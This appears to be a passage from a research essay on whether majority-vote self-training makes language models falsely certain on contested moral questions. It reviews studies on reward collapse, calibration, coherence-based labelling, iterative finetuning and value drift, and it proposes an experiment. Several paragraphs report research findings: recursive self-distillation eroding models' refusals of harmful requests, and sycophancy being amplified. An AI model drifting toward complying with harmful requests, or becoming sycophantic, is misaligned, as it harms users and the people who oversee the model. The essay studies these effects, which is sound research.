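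Under majority voting, the probabilities of the answer tokens moved away from the reference model much faster than those of the reasoning tokens. A penalty for moving away does little to prevent this, because the answer is only a few tokens long and changing it adds little to the total penalty. Accuracy stayed stable through ten epochs when the answer tokens were excluded from the update, so that training acted only on the reasoning and formatting. Giving the answer tokens a quarter of their usual weight was also safe. At half weight the model gradually got worse, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly.

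A model could lose the 45% on the exam question in two ways. It might stop writing arguments against reporting, or it might keep writing them but still answer "report". Experiments on moral questions often use the same few labels, such as "yes" and "no", for every question. This could help one label spread across questions, though none of these mathematics experiments tested that.

The timing of collapse varies widely between models. He et al. define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards match those that scoring against the correct answers would have given. Under settings chosen to cause it quickly, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse. This measure requires the correct answers, although the paper describes it as needing none.

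A developer training on value questions could not rely on the vote reward to detect damage, because the reward rises both while training is helping and after it has begun to do harm. Low answer variety would still reveal the crudest failure, a model that says "yes" to every dilemma, but it would miss a model that had become certain of "yes" on half the dilemmas and "no" on the other half.

### Calibration when the filter is correct

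*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested STaR-style training, in which a filter accepts only correct answers, for three rounds on the MATH problems with six models. We might expect this method to preserve calibration better than majority voting, which sometimes rewards wrong answers.

Their measure of confidence is close to stated certainty. After each solution, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". They then sorted the answers into groups by confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so a perfect score is 0.

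| Model | Accuracy, before and after STaR | Calibration error before | After STaR | After EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4%, 38.2% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7%, 43.2% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9%, 49.5% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3%, 3.5% | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6%, 7.4% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3%, 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |

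Training only on correctly identified successes clearly worsened calibration in just one of the six models Yeom and colleagues tested, although they argue that such training worsens it substantially. Qwen-3-4B's calibration error nearly tripled as its accuracy rose, evidently leaving it badly overconfident. In the other five models, the error changed by no more than 0.023, and in three of them it fell slightly. Even Qwen-3-4B's error fell on GSM8K, from 0.364 to 0.099, after the same training.

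EPICAR, an alternative to STaR, also uses the solutions that STaR discards. It trains the model to judge its own solutions, with "yes" as the target for right answers and "no" for wrong ones. Calibration error was lower than with STaR in four of the six models and higher in the two smallest. Like STaR, EPICAR can't train on the exam question unless someone decides which answer counts as right.

### Gains from sharpening

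There is a good case for sharpening on questions with right answers. Gkountouras and colleagues sorted 1,493 results from CANON training by whether the most frequent answer was right and whether it had at least half the votes.

| Most frequent answer before training | Results | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, under half the votes | 239 | +21.5 points |
| Right, at least half | 875 | +4.3 points |
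| Wrong, under half | 338 | +2.6 points |
| Wrong, at least half | 41 | −3.0 points |

The largest gains came where the model leaned towards the right answer but wasn't sure of it. The only losses came where it was confidently wrong, which was rare on these problems but not on the hard science questions in Ding's results for GPT-4.1. Nobody can tell which of these groups a value question belongs to, so a weak lead for one answer is no reason to expect a gain like the one in the first row.

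Training can also do more than strengthen existing answers. After CANON, the model solved 75 of 83 AMC problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 71, and 19 of 30 AIME 2025 problems, up from 14. The original model might have solved some of the additional problems with more attempts. But in a fresh comparison on AMC, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts per problem, up to 64. There was no such gain on MATH500 or the science questions of GPQA.

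In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, plain voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on AIME 2024 from 4.4% to 15.6%, but the number of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from nine to six. CANON instead widened the range of problems solved, perhaps because the model learns from a whole argument and from all of its responses, including those that disagree with the vote. If so, two methods that start from the same vote could have quite different effects on the range of answers to a value question.

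Training a model on wrong vote winners can still improve its performance on other problems. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the most frequent answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on these problems, rewarding it for matching the most frequent answer. After 100 steps, the winning answers were consistently wrong and agreement on them was still growing, but the model's accuracy had risen on both AIME 2024 and AMC.

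In a related test with the entropy reward, the model trained on six problems, one at a time, where the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. These were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so it was probably close to solving them already, and a general increase in confidence may have been enough to correct the answers.

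These benefits may also depend heavily on the model. Gkountouras and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved greatly at mathematics when trained with random or deliberately incorrect rewards, while other model families mostly did not. The training probably brought out skills the Qwen models had already learned.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues found a similar divide. They trained models on eight mathematics problems, with correct rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach its maximum reward and gained 29.7 points on MATH500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum in 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. They interpret a quick rise in reward as a sign of memorisation. When they made at least half of the training labels wrong, Llama did worse on new mathematics problems, although its training reward rose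 much as before.

The size of the training set also matters. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward, its general performance held steady for 600 steps if the set had 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed if it had 512 or more. Training on 32 problems also changed the model less, with a divergence from the original of 0.057, about half that for 512 problems. He and colleagues conclude that majority-vote training is safe on small, specialised sets.

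"Safe" here means that the model keeps its accuracy on other problems. On the 32 training problems, the vote reward approached 1, so the model was giving nearly the same answer every time. If those problems had been contested moral questions, the model could have lost almost all its uncertainty about them while its mathematics scores stayed the same or improved.

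## What has been measured on moral questions and traits

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run majority-vote self-training on contested value questions and measured the answer distribution before and after. Several related experiments provide partial evidence. Some train models on moral questions but select the answers by a method other than majority vote, and others repeatedly train models on their own outputs without selecting among them.

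### The nearest thing to a direct test

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, used majority votes to build training data from questions on which people disagree. Their method, MultiRole-R1, draws on GlobalOpinionQA (survey questions with different answers in different countries), ETHICS (short moral scenarios) and BBQ (ambiguous questions that test for social bias). It works as follows:

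1. The model proposes roles that are likely to disagree about a question, such as different nationalities or schools of moral philosophy.
2. It answers several times in each role, and a program keeps the most frequent answer for that role.
3. The program joins the reasoning from several roles into one long response, and the model trains on 2,700 of these.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for matching reference answers and for varied wording.

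ETHICS and BBQ questions have the same reference answer for every role, so the method takes a second vote across roles to reach a consensus. On the survey questions, the reference answer depends on the role, so the method combines the roles' different answers without requiring them to agree. If it treated the exam question like a survey question, a patient might always favour reporting and a classmate always oppose it, and both arguments would end up in the same training example. This repeats the separate-vote pattern, with roles in place of prompt versions. If it treated the exam question like an ETHICS question, the example could still contain both arguments, but it would end in a single verdict.

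Before training, a response contained one distinct answer option on average. After step 3, the average was 1.91 on GlobalOpinionQA and 1.38 on ETHICS. Reinforcement learning on reference answers alone reduced these averages to 1.73 and 1.32, while adding a reward for varied wording raised them to 2.07 and 1.41. Without that reward, the chance that at least one of five attempts matched the reference answer also fell on GlobalOpinionQA, so the model's attempts were probably becoming more alike.

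But these figures count the options that appear in one response, so a model that discusses both sides and then concludes "report" every time would score 2. Wang and colleagues did not publish how often the model reached each final answer. Their reinforcement learning also used reference answers, so its effects can't be attributed to voting.

The clearest disclosure from a developer is in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The Chinese company DeepSeek used its model's own "voting evaluation results" as feedback on open-ended questions that no program can check. The feedback came from a vote over several of the model's judgments of responses. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two responses, a vote over six judgments raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 87.0 to 89.6. DeepSeek credits the method with a significant improvement in "subjective evaluations".

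This differs from counting how often the model itself answers "report", but it could have a similar effect. If 55% of the judge's individual judgments favour a response that recommends reporting, 63% of the six-judgment votes that don't tie would favour it. DeepSeek does not state whether a close vote gives weaker feedback than a clear one, or how the training changed the model's answers to contested questions.

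### Selecting by argument quality

A model can also become more decisive about moral questions without any reward for agreeing with itself. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind trained a small version of the open model Gemma 4 to argue about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that a character in each one could fulfil either of two duties but not both.

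The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned viewpoint, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of arguments for quality, once in each order. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that did better in these comparisons earned more reward.

The reward depends on how well an argument compares with the others, not directly on how many reach the same verdict. If seven of the eight arguments favoured reporting the friend and one opposed it, the lone argument could still receive the highest reward, whereas under a majority vote it would receive none.

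The table shows the results after two passes through the dilemmas. All but the last row come from tests on other questions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, whichever party that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
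| Picks the reference moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Recognises an ambiguous dilemma as ambiguous | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| Reaches no stable preference when judging pairs of human-written arguments | 33.5% | 47.3% |

The model became more direct and more consistent, but its moral judgment did not improve on any test that could detect an improvement. A small point in its favour is that it recognised ambiguity more often, which suggests it wasn't simply ignoring the conflict. It did not become more decisive in everything it did, since it became less decisive when judging other people's arguments (last row).

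The fall in verdict changes is hard to interpret. If the model lost an irrational preference for the first option, it would change its verdict less often, which would be an improvement. But verdict changes would also fall if training moved the model's answers to the exam question from 55/45 to 99/1 in both orders. By chance alone, two draws would differ about half the time before training and about 2% of the time after. Telling these explanations apart would require sampling each order many times.

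If each verdict was a single draw, the rates imply that splits of 55/45 or closer made up at most 29% of the ambiguous dilemmas before training and at most 13% afterwards. So most of these dilemmas were probably not close calls for the model even before training.

Including four worked examples in the prompt, with no training, reduced verdict changes further, to 2.1%. The examples also made the model accept the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. Consistency under reordering is evidently easy to produce and is weak evidence that a model has thought harder about a dilemma.

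De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model and ran each configuration once. The same divergence between consistency and judgment appeared in two further runs, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning. Scores from a second, larger judge in the same model family changed in the same direction for indirectness and framing, but indirectness fell less, by 10.6 points.

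### Selecting labels that fit together

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) labels a whole set of questions at once, searching for labels that a model can easily predict from one another. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested it on moral judgments with four open models that had not been trained as assistants.

ICM starts with random labels on a few examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, proposes a label for it, and repairs any contradictions, such as "A is better than B" alongside "B is better than A". It keeps the change if the overall score improves, and sometimes even if it doesn't, which helps the search escape from a poor starting point. The main part of the score is

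$$\sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its provisional label, and $D_{-i}$ is the set of all the other questions with their current labels. The model then trains on the labels that the search settles on.

An invented example shows how this could affect close calls. Suppose a model splits 55/45 on each of ten dilemmas like the exam question when it is given each one alone. If the other nine are labelled "report", it gives "report" a probability of 90% on the tenth, and if they are labelled "do not report", it gives "do not report" 88%. Labelling all ten "report" then scores $10\ln 0.90 = -1.05$, and labelling all ten "do not report" scores $-1.28$. A mixture in which the model can find no pattern, so that each label has a probability of 50%, scores $-6.93$.

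Either uniform answer is far better than the mixture, and the two differ only slightly. The search would probably settle on one principle and apply it to all ten dilemmas, and the random starting labels could influence which one. Unlike a vote on each question, ICM could also give a question the model's less likely answer because that answer fits better with the others. With either method, the training data contain one answer per question and do not record the 55/45 split.

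On a sample from Norm Bank, a large collection of crowdsourced moral judgments, ICM's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models. On everyday moral scenarios from ETHICS, ICM was more accurate than asking the same models directly, raising accuracy from 65% to 86% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral-7B. Accuracy rose less on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant, from 52% to 60% for the Llama model. Training on ICM's labels matched training on human labels for most of the ETHICS tasks.

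Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models affirm the same human rights for different social groups. The average error rate was 12.0% for the untuned models, 9.9% for their chatbot versions and 4.1% with ICM. Coherence helps here because a model that affirms a right for one group and denies it to another has probably made a mistake, and a search that penalizes odd exceptions can correct it.

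However, these results don't show what happens to contested questions, because ETHICS excludes ambiguous items and keeps those on which people largely agreed, for example where at least four of five raters gave the same answer. A benchmark needs this filter because accuracy requires a reference answer, but it would probably have excluded the exam question.

Alizadeh and colleagues report accuracy, error rates and how often one trained model beat another, but no measure of the models' uncertainty. Their results support the claim that base models already contain a good deal of common moral opinion. The results do not rule out that the same training also made the models confident on every question where they had been nearly undecided.

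### Repeated training without selection

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against an automatic slide towards certainty. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers trained models on a small set of examples to give each one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and cynicism about human nature. They then had each model generate data to train the next model, and repeated the cycle.

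Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how strongly the responses showed the trait on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trial as amplification if the score rose at least 15 points above the seeded model's in any cycle from the fourth onward. When the models trained on documents they had written, only 12 of 270 trials met this criterion. In most trials the trait stayed about the same or faded.

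Training on chat responses gave similar results. The superstitious optimism grew in one setup with 24 seed examples but faded almost to nothing with 26. When the researchers repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same seeded model, changing only the random seeds, the trait never grew again. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats. With enough data, a trait could persist for at least 20 cycles without getting stronger.

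One feature of this design that matters for majority-vote training is that each cycle started again from the original model, so only the generated data carried the trait forward. If each new model kept 90% of its predecessor's difference from the original, about 35% of the seeded trait would remain after ten cycles ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). Perfect copying would maintain the trait, but it would grow only if new models showed it more strongly than their predecessors.

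The second feature is that the next model trained on the responses without any selection by content, which is close to the neutral case. If a model answers the exam question 55/45, its training data for the next model are also split about 55/45. A vote leaves only the winning answer in the data, so a model that learned the voted data perfectly would have no split left. The finding that traits mostly don't grow is therefore what the theory predicts for unselected data, and it doesn't show that voted data would be equally harmless.

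The trait score is also an average over 12 questions, so it can stay the same when a model loses uncertainty. For example, a model could go from 50/50 on every question to completely certain, cynical on six and hopeful on the other six, and its score would not change.

Roe and colleagues suggest that a loss of coherence acts as a natural brake. In one run where superstitious optimism reached its maximum, the responses had become little more than strings of emojis, which any developer would notice. The exam question has no such brake, because a model that answers "report" every time is still coherent, and nobody would spot the change by reading its responses one at a time.

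Training on generated text can change a model's output distribution even without selection. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) describes models that were repeatedly trained on generated political posts. Their average political lean shrank if the original posts were far to the left or right, grew if they were moderately left-wing, and reversed if they were moderately right-wing. The share of neutral posts tended to increase.

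Repeated self-training can move a model away from its initial behaviour even without majority voting. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained models to imitate what they would have written after seeing a harmless extra cue, with each update building on the last. Over many updates, models that had initially refused harmful requests became more willing to comply, while their performance in mathematics held up.

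### Preference training and existing leanings

When Roe and colleagues switched to DPO, traits often did grow. In each cycle, they used the latest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected. They continued training from the latest model, which also served as the reference model. In some runs the trait grew to an extreme.

This is the reset-reference effect again, since the penalty only discourages large moves within each cycle. When every cycle started from the original model instead, growth mostly disappeared. According to the abstract, it "vanishes", but there was one exception. With a constant learning rate and a large dataset, the trait still grew, though it stopped growing after the second cycle.

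Like ScPO, the voting method built on DPO, this kind of preference training always pushes in one direction. Roe and colleagues set that direction by preferring responses the newer model wrote, whereas ScPO sets it by preferring responses whose answer won a vote. If a trait is no stronger in the newer model than in the original, Roe and colleagues' procedure has no difference to amplify. A vote on the exam question, however, can create a difference from only a small lead.

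Roe and colleagues also tracked how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words in these runs. When the trait grew, this spread increased at first. A model can therefore write more varied text while its attitude becomes more fixed, so the variety of its arguments is not a reliable measure of how balanced its verdicts are.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when a model acquires its positions on topics such as abortion and immigration during ordinary post-training. At many points during training, they posed 550 questions, sampled five responses to each, and used GPT-4o to classify each response as supporting, neutral or opposing.

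Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations changed the models' positions the most, and did so early. When Llama-3-3B was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral response on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised its probability of giving a supportive response by 0.15. A model's starting split on a contested question can therefore depend on which set of conversations its developer chose.

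Earlier training also affects a model's political positions. For the open model family OLMo, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.91 between the positions in the pretraining data and those of the base model. After fine-tuning, the correlation between the positions in the fine-tuning data and those of the model was 0.96. The fine-tuning data took stronger positions than the pretraining data on five of eight policy issues, so fine-tuning may strengthen the model's existing leanings.

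Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training with standard datasets causes "minimal to no" change in values. Most of their figures fit this conclusion, but some changes are larger. On climate change, for example, support rose by 0.20 with one method and by 0.27 with another. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses usually take similar positions and differ mainly in style.

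To test this explanation, they built 9,453 pairs of responses, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When DPO trained Llama-3-3B to prefer support for immigration, which the model already tended to favour, support rose by 0.53. When the preferred responses opposed immigration, the model moved toward opposition but did not adopt it as its main position. SimPO, a related method without a reference model, raised support by 0.15. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, hardly changed it.

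ScPO would usually produce pairs of the first kind. On the exam question, its preferred and rejected responses would take opposite positions, and the preferred one would normally match the model's leaning. The rise of 0.53 is therefore the study's most relevant figure for majority-vote training. However, another model wrote the responses used to measure it, and ScPO would give a close vote much less weight. The figure is also an average over many immigration questions, so it doesn't show how evenly the model was split on any one of them.

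### The missing experiment

A direct test would need questions on which a model is measurably undecided, and these may be hard to find. Sauter and Schirmer observe that most models are decisive on individual scenarios, even ones designed to be ambiguous. Researchers would therefore have to select questions from a large pool by the model's measured vote share. The high-ambiguity scenarios of MoralChoice and the Reddit conflicts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* would supply more than 3,600 candidates. Researchers should also use surveys to confirm that informed people disagree about these questions, because a model can be undecided for lack of ability.

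With 200 samples, the standard error of a 55% vote share is 3.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to place a question in a band such as 50–60% or 60–75%. But some questions will fall in the 50–60% band by chance and leave it when measured again, even without training. The researchers should therefore use one set of samples to select questions and a fresh set to measure the baseline. They should also include questions with clear moral answers and some mathematics problems, to see whether any change is specific to questions with close votes.

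Each question needs several versions. The Reddit dataset already has nearly 30,000 altered versions of its posts. Some versions should change only the wording or the order of the options, others should change a detail that might matter morally, and some should be kept out of training. Half the versions should ask whether to report the friend and half whether to stay silent, so that a general drift towards "yes" isn't mistaken for a moral preference.

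That kind of drift is a serious possibility. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* found in experiments that collapse became more likely as the training set grew and as the starting model became less certain. In its simulations, models that started confident never collapsed. Collapse disappeared when the researchers read out answers in a way that cancelled any shift shared by all the problems. The starting model would be uncertain about contested questions by construction, so the experiment should compare small sets with large ones, for example 32 questions with 512.

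The core of the experiment would compare voted with unselected training data, and restarting with continuing:

| Training data in each round | Model at the start of each round | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| A random subset of the sampled responses | Original | Whether the persistence that Roe and colleagues found also holds for answer shares |
| A random subset of the sampled responses | Latest | How far chance and repetition alone move the split |
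| Only responses that match the vote | Original | Whether restarting protects the split after a vote |
| Only responses that match the vote | Latest | The full feedback loop |

The random subsets should be as large as the voted ones, so that all four arms involve the same amount of training. Restarting worked well for Roe and colleagues, but it may not protect a voted split, because it discards the changes in the model and keeps the data, which contain only one answer after a vote.

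Further arms would use reinforcement learning. One would copy the majority-vote reward that Zuo and colleagues used. A second, as a control, would draw the label at random from the model's own answers. The label would still be "report" 55% of the time, so under GRPO this would push the model towards the answer it already favours, about a sixth as hard as a 64-sample vote does. A third, also a control, would set the label by a fresh coin toss at every step, which would give no push on average. Comparing all three would separate the effect of the vote from that of rewarding agreement, and both from that of training on noise.

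Another arm could use the reward from *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is based on the whole distribution of votes instead of only the winning label. The reward was designed to be more reliable on reasoning problems, so its effect on closely split moral questions is unknown. The vote-based arms should also be run both with votes kept separate for each version and with votes pooled across versions, and both with the reference model fixed and with it reset.

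The main measure would be each answer's vote share in 200 samples per version, taken before, during and after training with the same sampler settings. Researchers could use these shares to calculate how much uncertainty remains within each version and how much has turned into differences between versions. They should also record whether the reasoning still contains arguments for the losing answer, and whether new considerations in the prompt can still change the verdict. Testing questions left out of training would show whether certainty spreads to them.

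When the vote is nearly tied, chance can decide the winner, so every arm needs many runs with different random seeds. With 20 runs, researchers could see whether the model becomes certain of "report" every time, as He and colleagues predict if the same answer keeps winning, or becomes certain of different answers in different runs. An average over the runs would hide the second outcome.

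## Whether the most frequent answer deserves to win

Even if such an experiment found that voting reliably makes a model certain of its most frequent answer, we would still need a reason to think that answer should win. There is a well-known reason for questions with right answers, but it holds only under certain conditions, and the exam question would have to meet them for the same reasoning to apply.

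### Why votes can find right answers

In 1785 Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that choose by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem assumes every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

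Majority voting magnifies even a slight tendency among voters to be right or wrong. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. If each is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 1,001 is almost always wrong.

Huang and colleagues had evidence that voting suited grade-school mathematics. For the GSM8K training questions, they plotted the vote share of PaLM-540B's most frequent answer against how often that answer was correct. They described vote share as "well calibrated" because the two rose together closely. This is a good reason to train on voted answers to those questions, but they needed the correct answers to make the plot.

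### When the samples share a mistake

Each sample from a model is a separate random draw, so samples meet the independence condition for any single question. But the model may favour the wrong answer to that question, which violates the competence condition, and more samples then only make the wrong answer more certain to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the two conditions. Once we hold fixed everything the voters have in common, such as misleading evidence, their votes become independent, but they may no longer be more likely right than wrong. Under a more realistic competence condition, the accuracy of a very large group approaches the proportion of cases in which the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half of those in which they favour neither side.

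We therefore can't tell from a model's average accuracy whether voting will help. Suppose a model is right 55% of the time on a set of two-option questions. If it is right 65% of the time on four fifths of them and 15% of the time on the rest, a large vote gets 80% of the questions right. If it is instead always right on two fifths of them and right 25% of the time on the rest, its average is still 55%, but a large vote gets only 40% right.

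Correlated errors also limit how much a larger vote can add. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper about competition mathematics, gives the effective number of votes as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the number of samples and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight samples are worth 2.6 independent ones. At 0.1, according to *Odds Law* (2026), even a thousand voters are worth only about ten.

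On hard questions the damage is easy to find. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew at least 64 responses from each of two small models to all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science benchmark. Voting made a correct answer less likely than a single response did on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because voting helped a great deal on some of the other questions. (Llama's results mean less, since random guessing would score 25%.)

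Models that reason at length make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model reasoned. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the model was usually wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, so voting was about as useful with reasoning as without it.

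More capable models have the same weakness. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in several forms, for example with the options reordered or the text paraphrased. About 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent across the forms, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. By their counts, consistent answers were wrong less often than inconsistent ones, about 6% of the time compared with about 34%. But a consistency filter would still have approved most of the wrong answers.

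Asking a second model doesn't solve the problem either. The two models were both wrong on 282 of the 4,264 items they had in common, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. Some of this overlap probably comes from questions that are hard for any model, but models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

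### If there is a moral truth, and if there isn't

A moral realist believes that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view the exam question may have a correct answer, and the model's votes might be evidence of what it is. The model has learned from human moral argument. If good arguments persuade people more often than bad ones, the model's responses may lean towards the truth, and voting would amplify that lean.

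The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that constructivists, who think that people create moral facts, can use the jury theorem as well as realists can, as long as the facts exist before the vote. But the theorem supports majority voting only if each response is more likely to be right than wrong. Alizadeh and colleagues found that models can do well on moral questions where people largely agree. On contested questions, nobody can check whether a model is right 55% of the time or 45%. According to the theorem, the majority answer would be more reliable than a single response in the first case and less reliable in the second.

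Even a realist who trusts the model has no reason to want it to be certain. Suppose that when a model splits 55/45 on a moral question, its more frequent answer is correct 60% of the time. Always giving that answer would be right 60% of the time, while sampling from the split would be right only 51% of the time. This is a good reason to give the more frequent answer when someone needs a single answer. But the right level of confidence would still be 60%, because more samples would only measure the split more precisely. A model trained to a 99/1 split would therefore be badly overconfident by the realist's own standard.

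A pluralist doubts that every moral question has one right answer. Loyalty to a friend and protection of the public may both matter, with no common standard that ranks one above the other. In that case, a model that sometimes gives each answer may represent the question correctly, and a model that always answers "report" leaves something out. A realist can think a moral question has one right answer and still accept that the evidence could leave it open, just as testimony can leave a jury unsure whether a defendant committed a crime.

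Pluralism gives a good reason to keep both answers available, but a much weaker one to preserve the exact 55/45 split. If neither answer is uniquely correct, it isn't obvious why 55/45 would be a better description than 50/50 or 70/30. The shares might be meant to reflect the strength of the reasons on each side, or the number of informed people who hold each view, but a model's shares aren't guaranteed to match either.

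### One model is not a jury

Jurors have lived different lives, whereas samples from one model all come from the same training text and later tuning. A thousand samples are therefore more like a thousand interviews with one person than a poll of a thousand people. If the tuning data favoured reporting misconduct, that lean would affect every sample. Bhatia and colleagues' experiments showed how much the choice of conversation data can change a model's positions.

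Post-training might also make a model more consistent without improving its answers. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 48 science questions. The most frequent answer received an average of 89% of the votes from the larger model and 82% from the smaller one, but it was right on 48% of the questions for both models. Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate a model's answers, but did not test that explanation. If it is correct, a large vote share on a moral question could result from the training method and indicate little about the strength of the arguments.

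A model can also be confident when it gives its minority answer. Bahuguna found that when one of Qwen2.5-7B's responses to a science question disagreed with its most frequent answer, the model still put nearly all its probability on the letter it chose, with median odds of at least 780 million to one over the next option. If moral questions work the same way, the 45% consists of complete arguments that reach "do not report" with near certainty.

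Developers have long faced a related choice with human annotators, who label training data. If three of five annotators call a comment hateful, a majority vote labels it hateful, just as if all five had agreed. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and argue that this practice mistakes real differences of perspective for noise. In one of their examples, annotators were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. They also describe workers who give the answer they think the client wants because they fear losing pay, so agreement among people can be artificial too.

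Some disagreement between annotators comes from carelessness, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to remove it. The vote also draws on several people who may know different things. A vote among one model's samples is harder to justify, because it discards the minority view without drawing on anyone else's knowledge.

### The case for settling on one answer

There are still good reasons to want a model to give a consistent answer. Someone who asks whether to report a friend for cheating may act on the answer, and two people in the same situation could get opposite advice because of a random draw. The problem is worse when an AI agent takes the actions itself, since it might draft a complaint to the examination board one day and help the friend conceal the cheating the next.

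A similar case arises in the philosophy of moral uncertainty, where a rule called My Favourite Theory tells people to choose an option that is permissible according to the moral theory they find most probable. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine John, who is split 50/50 between a pro-choice view and a radical anti-abortion view. If the rule lets John follow either view, he may try to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. They call this bizarre. A model that draws its verdict at random each time could behave similarly.

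Reflective equilibrium provides a more ambitious argument for settling disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with moral judgments about cases, looks for principles that explain them, and revises both until they fit together. The "wide" form also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them. Any judgment can change, so a thinker who begins with conflicting judgments about the exam question may properly end with one answer.

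Majority voting, however, drops "do not report" because fewer samples reached it, without looking for a principle that would explain the conflict. Reflection might instead lead to a principle that reconciles the two answers, such as "report if the cheating could put other people in danger", or it might favour the answer that began with less support.

Philosophers disagree about whether reflective equilibrium should include hesitant judgments. John Rawls, who developed the method, suggested discarding judgments a person makes with little confidence. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence may make a judgment likely to be rejected in the end but is no reason to dismiss it at the start. In an example from the same entry, someone with far-right commitments feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. Discarding those weak judgments at the start would remove the ones that might have changed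 the person's mind.

Acting doesn't require certainty either. An agent can choose "report", remember the choice, and act on it consistently while still treating the question as close. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) offers a repair of this kind for John's case, defending a version of the rule with a condition for ties. As MacAskill and colleagues explain, when two theories are equally probable, John may not follow the one he has violated more recently. This stops him from switching sides after the sabotage, although he remains as uncertain as before.

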